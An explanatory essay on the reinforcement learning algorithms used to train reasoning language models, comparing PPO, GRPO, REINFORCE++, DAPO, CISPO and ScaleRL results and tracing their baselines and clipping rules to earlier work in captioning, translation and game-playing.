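Nathan Lambert and colleagues published *Tulu 3* in November 2024, two months after OpenAI announced o1 and two months before DeepSeek-R1 appeared. They introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the final stage of training a general assistant, and credited earlier work with using the same idea for mathematics and code.

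They started from Llama 3.1 models that had already learned from example answers and from pairs of better and worse answers. The roughly 30,000 prompts came from GSM8K, MATH and a set of instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of words. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one nothing. The algorithm was PPO with a KL penalty. These are the scores before and after this stage:

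| Benchmark | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Average of 12 benchmarks | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The smaller run took 65 hours on 8 GPUs, or 520 GPU-hours, and the larger one 2,880.

PPO ran without trouble at this scale, but the gains were small. The team was finishing a general assistant and chose checkpoints partly to preserve its other skills. It passed over 8B versions that scored up to 89.4 on GSM8K because they tended to do worse elsewhere. The 70B model could write at most 2,048 tokens, and its divergence from the starting model stayed well below 1 throughout. Lambert and colleagues think the divergence stayed low probably because they had reduced the learning rate, after a higher one made the divergence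 explode in early trials.

*Tulu 3* is therefore mixed evidence on whether GRPO was needed. Its team had PPO, exact checks and a capable model, and did not need GRPO to get improvements. But although the team understood reinforcement learning well, it improved its 8B model by only one to three points in mathematics and saw nothing like o1. The missing ingredients were long answers, harder problems and a willingness to let the model change a great deal. These results gave readers little reason to expect that more of the same training could add tens of points.

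The experiments also bear on how to start a critic, and PPO evidently does not depend on one particular way of doing it. The VAPO team blamed critics copied from reward models for much of PPO's failure on long answers, whereas Lambert and colleagues found that starting from a reward model worked better than starting from a copy of the policy. Hu and colleagues, whose model also produced long answers, started their critic from the same base model as the policy, with a new output layer of random weights.

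### Training without a critic

Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on the 2024 AIME, close to the 77.9% of R1-Zero, without either a critic or GRPO. For each answer $y_i$ in a group, its update follows

$$(r_i - \bar{r})\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i|x) \;-\; \frac{\tau}{2}\,\nabla\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i|x)}\right)^2$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward. The first term is REINFORCE with the group mean as its baseline. The second pulls the model back towards the version that wrote the answers, with a strength set by τ. This takes the place of clipping, and there are no ratio weights and no division by the standard deviation. At the first update on a batch the two versions are identical, so the second term has no gradient and the method is exactly REINFORCE with a baseline.

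Moonshot lists better policy optimization among the key ingredients of its success, along with longer answers, so its engineers thought the algorithm mattered. But they used a different algorithm from DeepSeek's and got a similar result. Since Moonshot had a working alternative on the day DeepSeek-R1 came out, GRPO itself was probably not essential to reasoning training.

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) went further and removed the group. It subtracts the whole batch's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so it needs only one answer per prompt. The batch average is a valid baseline but a crude one, because it ignores how hard each problem is for the model. If half the answers in a batch are right, every right answer gets an advantage of +1, whether the model solves that problem 90% of the time or 10% of the time. With the group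 mean as the baseline, a right answer to the harder problem would get nine times the advantage of a right answer to the easier one (0.9 against 0.1, before any division).

A second version, for harder tasks, subtracts the group mean and then divides by the standard deviation of the batch. Since that division affects every prompt equally, the scoring rule is RLOO with a different scale. Hu, Liu and colleagues describe this version as equivalent to PPO with λ = 1 and the group mean as the baseline in place of the critic.

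Hu, Liu and colleagues compared the first version of REINFORCE++ with GRPO by training a Qwen2.5-Math base model on MATH, using several answers per prompt. REINFORCE++ scored 21.0 to GRPO's 19.0 on the 2024 AIME and 60.5 to 59.2 on the 2023 AMC, an easier competition, but GRPO scored higher on MATH-500, 73.0 to 72.0. REINFORCE++ had a larger lead on logic puzzles, 62.1 to 55.7. They also used each method to train on only the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. GRPO reached 95% on those problems and 0% on the 2025 exam, while REINFORCE++ reached 71% and 2.5%. They present this as catastrophic overfitting by GRPO, but 2.5% is less than one problem, so neither model learned much that carried over to the 2025 exam.

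Other teams also succeeded with older methods. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) lists SimpleRL, which trained a 7B model with PPO on 8,000 problems, and T1, which trained a 14B model with a REINFORCE-style method on 30,000.

### Why small comparisons disagree

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model on puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. A program can generate any number of these puzzles, control their difficulty and check the answers. After training on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven islanders, the model's average accuracy rose from 19% to 89%. On puzzles with eight islanders, a size it had never seen, accuracy rose from 1% to 67%. Relative to its starting scores, the model also improved by 125% on the AIME and 38% on the AMC.

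The main run used a modified REINFORCE++, which the team then compared with PPO and GRPO on the same puzzles. PPO had the highest accuracy and reward but was "138% slower" than REINFORCE++, which presumably means it took about 2.4 times as long. GRPO did worst on almost every measure. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replications, notes that this PPO run set λ and the discount factor to 1. It cautions that a ranking from one set of puzzles may not hold for mathematics or programming, and cites good results with GRPO and its variants elsewhere, including a 7B model from Xiaomi that used clip-higher and dynamic sampling.

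In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, from December 2025, the newest method came first. Yongsheng Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, the number puzzle, and tested it on four other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| MATH | 23.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
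| BIG-Bench Hard | 35.3 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

DAPO did best here without dynamic sampling, which added over 25% to the time per step and did not improve accuracy. In DAPO's own step-by-step results, dynamic sampling had produced the largest gain of any change.

The rankings from these studies, and from the tuned comparison by Xiong and colleagues, contradict one another:

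| Study | Training task | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Logic puzzles | PPO, REINFORCE++, GRPO |
| Hu, Liu and colleagues | Mathematics with a Python tool | REINFORCE++ with group mean (24.1), GRPO (22.6), PPO (21.9) |
| Xiong and colleagues | Mathematics | GRPO (56.3), REINFORCE (53.9), PPO (52.5) |
| *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* | Countdown, tested on GSM8K | DAPO (53.3), GRPO (50.8), PPO (50.3) |

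Some of the disagreement may come from batch size. Wei and colleagues found that PPO does better than GRPO with small batches, but that GRPO catches up with large ones. Xie and colleagues, who list a batch size of 8 for their main run, found that PPO did better. Xiong and colleagues collected 4,096 answers at a time, and GRPO did better in their comparison. These results fit the batch-size explanation, though the studies also differ in many other ways.

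Tuning is another likely cause. A team usually knows its own method best and may run the competitors with default settings. A single setting can affect results more than the choice of algorithm, as λ did in DeepSeek's test of PPO. In Lian's experiments, GRPO did clearly worse with a KL coefficient of 0.04 than with 0.01, and worse with two answers per prompt than with four. PPO has more to tune than GRPO because it also has a critic, so an untuned comparison tends to favor GRPO. Xiong and colleagues tuned every method, so their result is the best evidence here for a real advantage over PPO, with a lead of 3.8 points on one model and 1.5 on the other.

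GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, even before counting variation between training runs. The half-point gap between PPO and GRPO in Lian's table is therefore too small to distinguish from chance, and DAPO's 2.5-point lead is not much stronger evidence of a real difference. These comparisons also appear to rest on one training run per method, so rerunning them with a different random seed could change the order.

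Test settings alone can produce larger differences than these. Lian varied only the maximum answer length of a finished reasoning model with 950 million parameters, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 52.2% with 2,500 tokens to 73.4% with 16,000. A method that teaches a model to write longer answers can therefore look worse under a tight limit and better under a loose one.

For these reasons, the rankings are weak evidence of which algorithm is best. The studies' shared finding that all these algorithms raised the scores is more useful.

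### A minimal version of the newer recipe

He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *JustRL*, asked whether the refinements that had accumulated since DeepSeek-R1 were needed. Their recipe is not a return to an older algorithm, because it uses GRPO with clip-higher. But it omits the KL penalty, dynamic sampling, length penalties and changes of settings during the run. They applied it to two 1.5B models that had already learned to reason by imitating larger ones, and averaged the scores over nine mathematics benchmarks:

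| Starting model | Before | After | Best more complex method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.7% | 54.9% | 53.1% (ProRL-V2) |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 56.7% | 64.3% | 63.8% (QuestA) |

ProRL-V2 used nine training stages with changing settings. QuestA gave the model partial solutions as hints and later removed them. The minimal recipe used the same settings for both models, and the first model improved steadily for more than 4,000 steps.

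JustRL estimates that it used half as much compute as ProRL-V2, assuming that dynamic sampling made ProRL-V2 discard half of its answers. Without that assumption, the two used about the same amount, as the paper more or less acknowledges. JustRL also needed a lot of compute, since each run occupied 32 GPUs for about 15 days, or some 11,500 GPU-hours.

The team also tried adding two common refinements to the first model's run. DAPO's penalty for answers near the length limit lowered the score on the 2024 AIME from 55% to 50%. Adding a more lenient checker as well, meant to stop correct answers from being marked wrong, lowered it to 45%. In both cases entropy fell to less than half its usual level. The same length penalty had raised DAPO's score by 3 points. A refinement can evidently help one recipe and harm another, so it is hard to argue that reasoning training needed any particular one.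 The experiment covers only small models and mathematics, and the team could not say which part of its recipe made the difference.

### Would PPO have worked earlier?

A successful PPO run in 2025 shows that PPO can train a reasoning model given everything else available that year, but not that a team with PPO would have succeeded in 2021 or 2022. An earlier team would have had to find out things that the Open-Reasoner-Zero team already knew, and make materials that the Open-Reasoner-Zero team could simply use.

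The value of λ is the clearest example. Open-Reasoner-Zero set both λ and the discount factor to 1, which it notes is typically considered suboptimal in reinforcement learning, and reached 48% on the 2024 AIME. The VAPO team's plain PPO started from the same base model but used the usual λ of 0.95, and it reached only 5%. Other settings differed too, but an earlier team could easily have got the 5% result and given up.

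Still, λ is a single number between 0 and 1, and 1 is an obvious value to try. In Open-Reasoner-Zero's comparison, the reward also rose with λ at 0.95, only more slowly and less steadily, so a team might have seen enough progress to keep experimenting. The team could also have avoided the problem by dropping the critic and using REINFORCE with an average reward as the baseline.

Sampling many answers per prompt was another advantage. People who trained language models with PPO often sampled one, whereas Open-Reasoner-Zero sampled 64, which gave it a much better chance of solving a hard problem at least once. Sampling more answers requires money and software that generates text quickly, but no new idea. *Tulu 3* describes generation as a frequent bottleneck, and its team relied on vLLM, a fast generation program released in 2023.

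Training problems would have been harder to find. Open-Reasoner-Zero drew on several collections from 2024 and 2025, and used a language model to remove problems that were too easy or too hard. An earlier team would have had GSM8K and MATH, both from 2021. Hu, Zhang and colleagues found that training on MATH alone soon stopped producing gains, so the results would have been less impressive. But Xie and colleagues needed fewer than 5,000 puzzles, which a short program could have generated in any year.

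The hardest advantage to measure is knowing that success was possible. Open-Reasoner-Zero set out to reproduce a result that DeepSeek had already described, including the prompt format and the growth in answer length. Around step 680 of the 7B run, reward and answer length both began to rise faster. A team that did not expect this might have stopped before then, or treated the growing length as a fault and penalized it. *Tulu 3* shows what can happen without that expectation, since its team had most of the ingredients but used them cautiously and made a modest gain.

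This objection is a good reason not to treat the replications as proof that reasoning training could have come years earlier, but it gives much less support to the view that GRPO was what had been missing. A team with GRPO in 2022 would also have needed many answers per prompt, suitable problems, fast software and the confidence to continue. Only the trouble with λ is specific to PPO, and GRPO avoids it because it has no such setting.

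The replications also started from existing 2024 models, Llama 3.1 for *Tulu 3* and Qwen2.5 for Open-Reasoner-Zero. What a model has already learned affects how well the training works. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B for correct and properly formatted answers to Countdown puzzles. Both models improved faster, especially early on, if they had first been trained to imitate reasoning written as a conversation. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 0.5B model was trained using PPO with λ at 1, 64 answers per prompt and a large set of problems, but it solved only 1% of the 2024 AIME.

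## What the refinements add in long training runs

Most of the comparisons so far were short by commercial standards. A refinement that makes little difference over a few hundred updates could matter much more over several thousand, because an unstable method may take that long to break down. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this with more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, including a single run of 100,000. It puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours too, though on an older chip.

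### A curve for long runs

Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters that had already learned to reason by imitating about 32 billion tokens of worked reasoning. The team had about 53,000 mathematics problems for reinforcement learning and kept 1,000 of them for testing. Each update used 16 answers to each of 48 problems, and each answer could be up to about 14,000 tokens long. Every 100 updates, the team measured the pass rate on the test problems.

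They then fitted an S-shaped curve that gives the pass rate $R$ after an amount of compute $C$:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling, which the model would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. Suppose, as an invented example, that the pass rate starts at 0.31 and the ceiling is 0.61. The possible gain is 0.30, so at $C_{\text{mid}}$ the pass rate is 0.46. For two values of $B$ that the team measured, the share of the possible gain is:

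| Compute | B = 1.77 | B = 2.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of C_mid | 23% | 20% |
| C_mid | 50% | 50% |
| Twice C_mid | 77% | 80% |
| Four times C_mid | 92% | 94% |
| Eight times C_mid | 98% | 98% |

The last few percent of the possible gain take a lot of compute, so the methods differ in GPU-hours even though the columns look similar. To reach 94% of the gain, a run needs 3.9 times $C_{\text{mid}}$ if $B$ is 2.01 and 4.7 times if it is 1.77. With the midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours that the team fitted to its final recipe, that comes to about 10,000 and 12,000 GPU-hours, so the less efficient method needs 20% more.

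A lower ceiling is a more serious defect, because extra compute cannot make up for it. But a ceiling is always an extrapolation. For the run of 100,000 GPU-hours, an S-shaped curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half closely and gave a ceiling of 0.645. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data, although the run levelled off near 0.65. This is some reason to trust the S-shaped curve, at least for stable runs. The team trained three times with the same recipe and estimated the margin of error for a ceiling at ±0.02.

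### Adding refinements and taking them away

The baseline was GRPO without a KL penalty and with asymmetric clipping, so it already included two refinements. After switching to a system that sampled and trained at the same time, Khatri and colleagues changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Effect on the fitted ceiling |
|---|---|
| Compute the output layer at higher precision | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
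| Replace DAPO's loss with CISPO or GSPO | Rose by a large margin |
| Leave out prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong | Rose |
| Stop using problems once the model solves at least 90% of attempts | Rose |
| Average over all the tokens in a prompt's answers | Highest of three averaging rules |
| Divide by the batch's standard deviation, or not at all | Little difference |

Even the upper clipping limit in DAPO's loss affected the ceiling, which rose as the limit got looser and then fell again.

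The team combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. Its ceiling was 0.61, higher than those of the team's versions of GRPO, DAPO and two other published recipes. They then reversed the choices one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time all the ceilings were within the margin of error of one another. Returning to lower precision, which had seemed to lower the ceiling by 0.09, made little difference. Returning to DAPO's loss reduced $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77 but left the ceiling about the same.

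Khatri and colleagues think that a refinement can be redundant in a good recipe and still provide stability elsewhere, which would explain why these results seem to conflict. Higher precision helps a lot with the losses of GRPO and DAPO, which are sensitive to numerical errors, but an 8B model trained with CISPO hardly needs it. The team kept higher precision because it helped a larger model, even with CISPO. They kept CISPO partly because it is easy to tune. It performed about equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8 on the probability ratio, whereas DAPO's loss needs a carefully chosen limit.

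The runs that tested one change at a time may also exaggerate differences in the ceiling. Most lasted 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and the fits left out the first 1,500, which leaves roughly 15 measurements for a curve with three adjustable numbers. The baseline was close to breaking down by the end of these runs, and a run that is starting to fail levels off early. A low fitted ceiling may therefore partly reflect instability, which another refinement could fix just as well.

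### Breakdowns and how late they come

The refinements made the clearest difference to stability. The baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Adding only higher precision extended this to about 6,000 GPU-hours, and adding only CISPO extended it to about 7,000. ScaleRL was still stable at 16,000 GPU-hours and, with larger batches, at 100,000.

The breakdowns usually followed a rise in the share of answers cut off at the length limit. Once that share reached 10% to 15%, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention. In ScaleRL's runs on the 8B model, the share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training.

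The team's version of DeepSeek's recipe, with the usual clipping range of 0.2, became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. But DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO for 10,400 updates and was still getting good results, so GRPO does not inevitably fail in long runs. DeepSeek also used a far looser clipping range for at least the first reinforcement learning stage of R1. Newer algorithms can become unstable too. Several GSPO runs diverged partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed the problem for the 8B model but not for a larger mixture-of-experts model, although GSPO's inventors had promoted it as a way to stabilize such models.

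A breakdown after 3,500 GPU-hours would have been hard to mistake for a failure of the whole idea. The pass rate rose fastest during the first pass through the problems, which took about 1,500 GPU-hours. A team using the baseline would have seen it rise steeply, then more slowly through a second pass, before it deteriorated.

Other changes to ScaleRL raised the ceiling by more than the margin of error:

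| Version of ScaleRL | Ceiling | Midpoint, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model, usual settings | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 2,048 answers per update instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Llama 4 Scout instead of the 8B model | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Scout is a mixture-of-experts model from Meta that uses 17 billion parameters for each token. It overtook the 8B model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. That comparison leaves out the greater compute used to pretrain Scout, but it suggests that a better starting model can improve performance more than any single refinement in the recipe.

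### Why two programs disagree about the same token

Higher precision helps because it reduces the mismatch between the probabilities that the sampling and training programs compute. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this mismatch to the number format. Most laboratories now train with BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. FP16, an older 16-bit format, rounds eight times more finely, so its next number after 1 is about 1.001, but it cannot represent numbers as large or as small.

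Small errors add up over a long answer. Suppose rounding changes each token's probability by 1%, up or down at random. For an answer of 5,000 tokens, the two programs' probabilities for the whole answer would typically differ by a factor of two. With errors an eighth as large, they would differ by about 9%.

A mixture of experts makes this worse because it sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. If two experts are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can lead the sampling program to use one and the training program the other, which can greatly change the token's probability.

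Qi and colleagues tested several algorithms on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They chose 1,460 problems from MATH that the model initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so that a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. These are the best scores on the training problems, with two figures where the team reports results from two software packages:

| Method | Format | Best score | Outcome |
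|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73%, 84% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with a capped correction for each token | BF16 | 82%, 88% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with a correction for the whole answer | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Policy gradient with probability ratios | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

The GRPO in the table is the Dr. GRPO variant. The corrections are importance-sampling weights, which compare the training program's probability with the sampling program's. They require an extra calculation that increases training compute by roughly 25%. With FP16, the differences between the algorithms almost disappeared, and the plain policy gradient did as well as the others. FP16 also gave better results with a 14B model and a 30B mixture of experts. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that FP16's narrow range could cause engineering problems in extremely large models.

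The mismatch came with newer tools. Researchers were training networks in FP16 by 2017, and BF16 became the norm only after hardware that supported it became widespread. A team that trained in FP16 in the early 2020s would have avoided much of the mismatch by accident. A team that used BF16 could have changed a setting if it had worked out what was wrong. Even the worst GRPO run in the table reached 73% before it collapsed.

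### Answers that are many updates old

Refinements also matter when sampling and training run at the same time, because the answers then come from an older version of the model. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, a 2026 paper, tested this with Qwen3-1.7B by delaying the answers by 128 steps. Plain GRPO reached 35.3%, a version with corrected ratios 55.4%, and the paper's own method 59.0%. This is one of the largest benefits measured for a refinement, but the delay is extreme. R1-Zero's oldest answers were 15 updates old, and ScaleRL allows a lag of 8.

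*Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) compares GRPO with and without simultaneous sampling and training. GRPO did worse on all sixteen reported scores, by 2 to 35 points, when the two ran at the same time. The paper's refinement recovered most of the loss, so its main benefit is letting a laboratory use its hardware more fully without losing much accuracy. A team willing to leave some hardware idle could have had the higher scores with plain GRPO by waiting for sampling to finish before training.

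### What the newest open-weight models use

Technical reports from 2026 show little agreement on the update rule. DeepSeek still used GRPO for V4, whose larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained a separate specialist for each subject, with GRPO settings close to those of its earlier models. It replaced a later stage of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which one model writes answers and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities.

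*GLM-5* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also describes using GRPO for the reasoning stage. The loss has no KL penalty and uses DAPO's clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.28. It keeps the division by each group's standard deviation and the averaging within each answer, the two features that Dr. GRPO removed. It adds IcePop, a filter that ignores any token whose probabilities in the sampling and training programs differ by more than a factor of two. The report describes this stage as entirely on-policy, meaning the answers always come from the current model. Clipping then has almost no effect, and the method is close to REINFORCE with a group baseline and a filter for numerical errors.

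GLM-5 also had a more dramatic failure, in which performance fell drastically within a few steps. Its attention mechanism uses only the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions, and the failure occurred with some fast programs that do not always select the same positions for the same input. A slightly slower program that always selects the same ones solved the problem.

Smaller and more specialized projects combine several refinements. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes GRPO with equal token weights, a filter that removes prompts whose responses all get the same reward, and a correction for the mismatch between programs. It says the changes to GRPO's loss are standard in recent open systems. For a model trained to write olympiad proofs, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) lists dynamic sampling and capped importance-sampling weights.

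In *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, Pan (2026) reviewed the reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters, published between January 2025 and June 2026. Among the later models, LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 was trained with GSPO and MiniMax-M2 with CISPO. The most commonly stated refinement was equal token weights, which appeared in only three reports. Four reports described dropping the KL penalty. Some developers may have used methods they did not mention, but no refinement to the update rule appears necessary.

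Most proposed refinements have not been widely adopted. Pan counted 1,598 papers that proposed a general reinforcement learning method for language models in the same 18 months. Seven major open-source training frameworks adopted only 37 of these methods between them. The adopted methods often address problems in large runs, and their papers were more likely to include experiments on models with at least 30 billion parameters (41% against 10%). Users of the frameworks publicly reported 48 training failures, of which 12 involved a mismatch between sampling and training and 23 were collapses with no named cause. Users rarely report failures, so the true numbers are probably much higher.

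### A comparison of model scale and loss function

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, put 51 algorithms into one framework and did about 240 training runs with some of them. The models were Qwen 2.5 versions with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the main benchmark was GSM8K. Li concluded that the choices matter to very different degrees:

| Choice | Approximate effect on the score |
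|---|---|
| Model scale | 50 points |
| Training paradigm | 10 points |
| Fresh answers rather than a fixed dataset | 9 points |
| Loss function | 1 point |

The order agrees with ScaleRL's results, but the figures are much less reliable. The runs took about 235 GPU-hours in total, less than a thousandth of what Khatri and colleagues used. The models had already been trained to follow instructions. Before Li's training, the smallest scored 20% and the largest 76%, so the figure for scale mostly measures what the models could already do. Some of the variation came from formatting. The 3B model scored 11% under strict answer-formatting rules and 63% under lenient ones.

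The figure for the loss function comes mainly from 20 variants of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers from a fixed dataset. None was significantly better than ordinary DPO. But with five runs per variant, and given how much DPO's results vary between runs, the standard error of a comparison is about 1.4 points, so the experiment could not have detected a one-point improvement.

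The reinforcement learning methods differed much more. The 1.5B model started at 31.2% and rose to 58.0% with GRPO and 39.6% with GSPO, but fell to 5.2% with CISPO. The GSPO and CISPO figures come from checkpoints after the first of three passes through the data. The CISPO run failed, with invalid values in its KL calculation and clipping on 73% to 85% of the tokens. Li had limited the ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2, whereas Khatri and colleagues got good results with caps of 4 to 8. The failure therefore probably came from the settings or the code, which can ruin a run even when the algorithm is sound.

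### Whether these effects could separate success from failure

Of the refinements for which Khatri and colleagues give figures, higher precision raised the ceiling the most, from 0.52 to 0.61. A laboratory that stopped at 0.52 would have had a worse model but would still have known that reasoning training worked. A roughly hundredfold difference in efficiency could explain a delay of several years, but the difference between CISPO and DAPO's loss is only about 20% more compute.

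Early collapse is the only effect here that could have hidden the opportunity. GLM-5's training collapsed within a few steps, and MiniMax had similar trouble with its new architecture. Both developers had adopted new attention mechanisms to make large models cheaper to run. A team that used an ordinary model and paused training while sampling new answers would have avoided most of these problems.

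The refinements help explain how laboratories have kept reasoning training going for so long. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor, o3, and a method that breaks down early would waste most of such an increase. This concerns progress after the first reasoning models, but the puzzle about timing is about the first substantial gains. ScaleRL cannot show directly how those gains begin, because its models had already learned to reason by imitation. Open-Reasoner-Zero started from a base model and achieved them with PPO and few of the later refinements.

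## What was known about policy-gradient training by 2020

By 2020, researchers had REINFORCE (1992), GAE (2015) and PPO (2017). They had also spent years using policy gradients to train text generation models, mostly for image captioning and translation, and had tried most of the ideas that later went into GRPO and DAPO. They had much less evidence about which of these ideas would work together on long answers.

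### Baselines without a critic

Ronald Williams's 1992 paper on REINFORCE already included a baseline. *BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces the algorithms used in reasoning training to Williams's paper and to policy-gradient theory from 1999. It also cites a 2004 analysis of which baselines remove the most noise.

By 2016, people who trained caption writers had a practical reason to avoid a critic. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, noted that training two networks on each other's outputs can be unstable. Their model first learned to imitate human captions. It then trained on CIDEr, a score that a program computes by comparing a caption with several human ones. For each image, the model sampled one caption at random and wrote another greedily, by always choosing the most probable next word. The greedy caption's score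 was the baseline:

$$A = r(\text{sampled caption}) - r(\text{greedy caption})$$

With right-or-wrong rewards, this rule makes the model learn only from successes when the greedy answer is wrong, because a correct sample gets an advantage of +1 and a wrong one gets 0. If the greedy answer is right, the model learns only from failures. The rule still works on average, and ReMax later used it for language models.

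Self-critical training raised the best CIDEr score on the public test server from 104.9 to 114.7. In a separate comparison on a fixed test set, imitation alone scored 90.9, an earlier REINFORCE method with a learned baseline scored 104.9, and self-critical training scored 106.3. Reinforcement learning added about 15 points, and the choice of baseline accounted for less than 2 of them. Comparisons of GRPO with older methods nine years later show much the same proportions.

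Papers credit different sources for the leave-one-out baseline that RLOO uses. *Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation in Discrete Latent Variable Models* (2021) credits Salimans and Knowles (2014), Huang and colleagues cite Kool, and Luo's *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020) credits Mnih and Rezende (2016). Luo used the baseline to train image-captioning models, with five samples per image. Compared with the greedy baseline, it raised a Transformer's CIDEr score from 126.6 to 129.6. With another model, it scored higher in all five paired runs, by 0.6 points on average. A single extra sample was a worse baseline than the greedy caption, because one sample gives a noisy estimate of the average.

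Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, applied the same idea to the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. They sampled several tours from their model for each set of 20 cities and calculated each tour's baseline from the others. This needed less data than sampling one tour per set. A tour's length would now be called a verifiable reward. They also tested a single sample with the batch average as its baseline, which is how REINFORCE++ scores answers.

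*SMArT* (2019) and *Meshed-Memory Transformer for Image Captioning* (2019) both used GRPO's baseline, the plain group mean, subtracting the mean reward of all the captions generated for an image. The captions came from beam search, which keeps the most probable sequences instead of sampling at random, so the mean was not quite the model's expected reward.

Translation researchers had something closer still. Minimum risk training, which dates from 2003 and reached neural translation in 2016, samples several translations of a sentence and gives each a weight

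$$Q_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x)^a}{\sum_j \pi_\theta(y_j|x)^a}$$

It then follows the gradient of the weighted average reward, $\sum_i Q_i r_i$. Apart from a constant factor, working out that gradient gives

$$\sum_i Q_i \Big(r_i - \sum_j Q_j r_j\Big) \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i|x)$$

This is REINFORCE with a weighted group mean as the baseline. The exponent $a$ was commonly 0.005, which gives a translation 1,000 times as probable as another only 3.5% more weight. Because the weights are almost equal, the update is nearly identical to GRPO's without the division by the standard deviation. At least two open-source translation toolkits included minimum risk training by 2017.

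### Changes to PPO's clipping

PPO's clipping doesn't limit how hard an update pushes down an action that has a negative advantage and a high probability ratio. Ye, Liu and colleagues met this problem while training a program to play the video game *Honor of Kings* one against one, which they describe in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their system collected games from many older versions of the policy, so some ratios were very large. Their dual-clip PPO adds a second limit, $c$, for negative advantages. If $c$ is 3, the update doesn't push down an action with a negative advantage once its ratio has passed 3.

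Dual clipping was meant to stabilize training, whereas DAPO's looser upper limit is meant to preserve variety in the model's outputs. Dual clipping is closer in purpose to CISPO's cap, although CISPO keeps a limited gradient where dual clipping removes it. IMPALA, a 2018 system from DeepMind, is an even closer match to CISPO. It capped the probability ratio and used the result as the weight in a REINFORCE-style update.

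Some researchers already worked at large scale. For the game project, Ye and colleagues used 600,000 processor cores and 1,064 GPUs, ran sampling and training at the same time, and chose large batches because the gradients were noisy.

DAPO's argument about rare tokens appeared in Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*. They considered a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0.5 and −50, which the policy initially takes 20%, 60% and 20% of the time. In their simplified version of PPO, each update moves the sampled action's probability to the clipping limit and spreads the difference evenly over the other two. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the expected change in the best action's probability after one update is:

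| Sampled action | Chance of sampling it | Change in the best action's probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.2 | +0.04 | +0.008 |
| Second best | 0.6 | −0.06 | −0.036 |
| Worst | 0.2 | +0.02 | +0.004 |
| Expected change | | | −0.024 |

The best action becomes less likely on average, because the second-best action starts out more probable and its probability is therefore allowed to rise more. After six updates, the best action's expected probability is about 0.001. In experiments on this problem and a similar one with random starting points, about 30% of runs got stuck on an inferior action.

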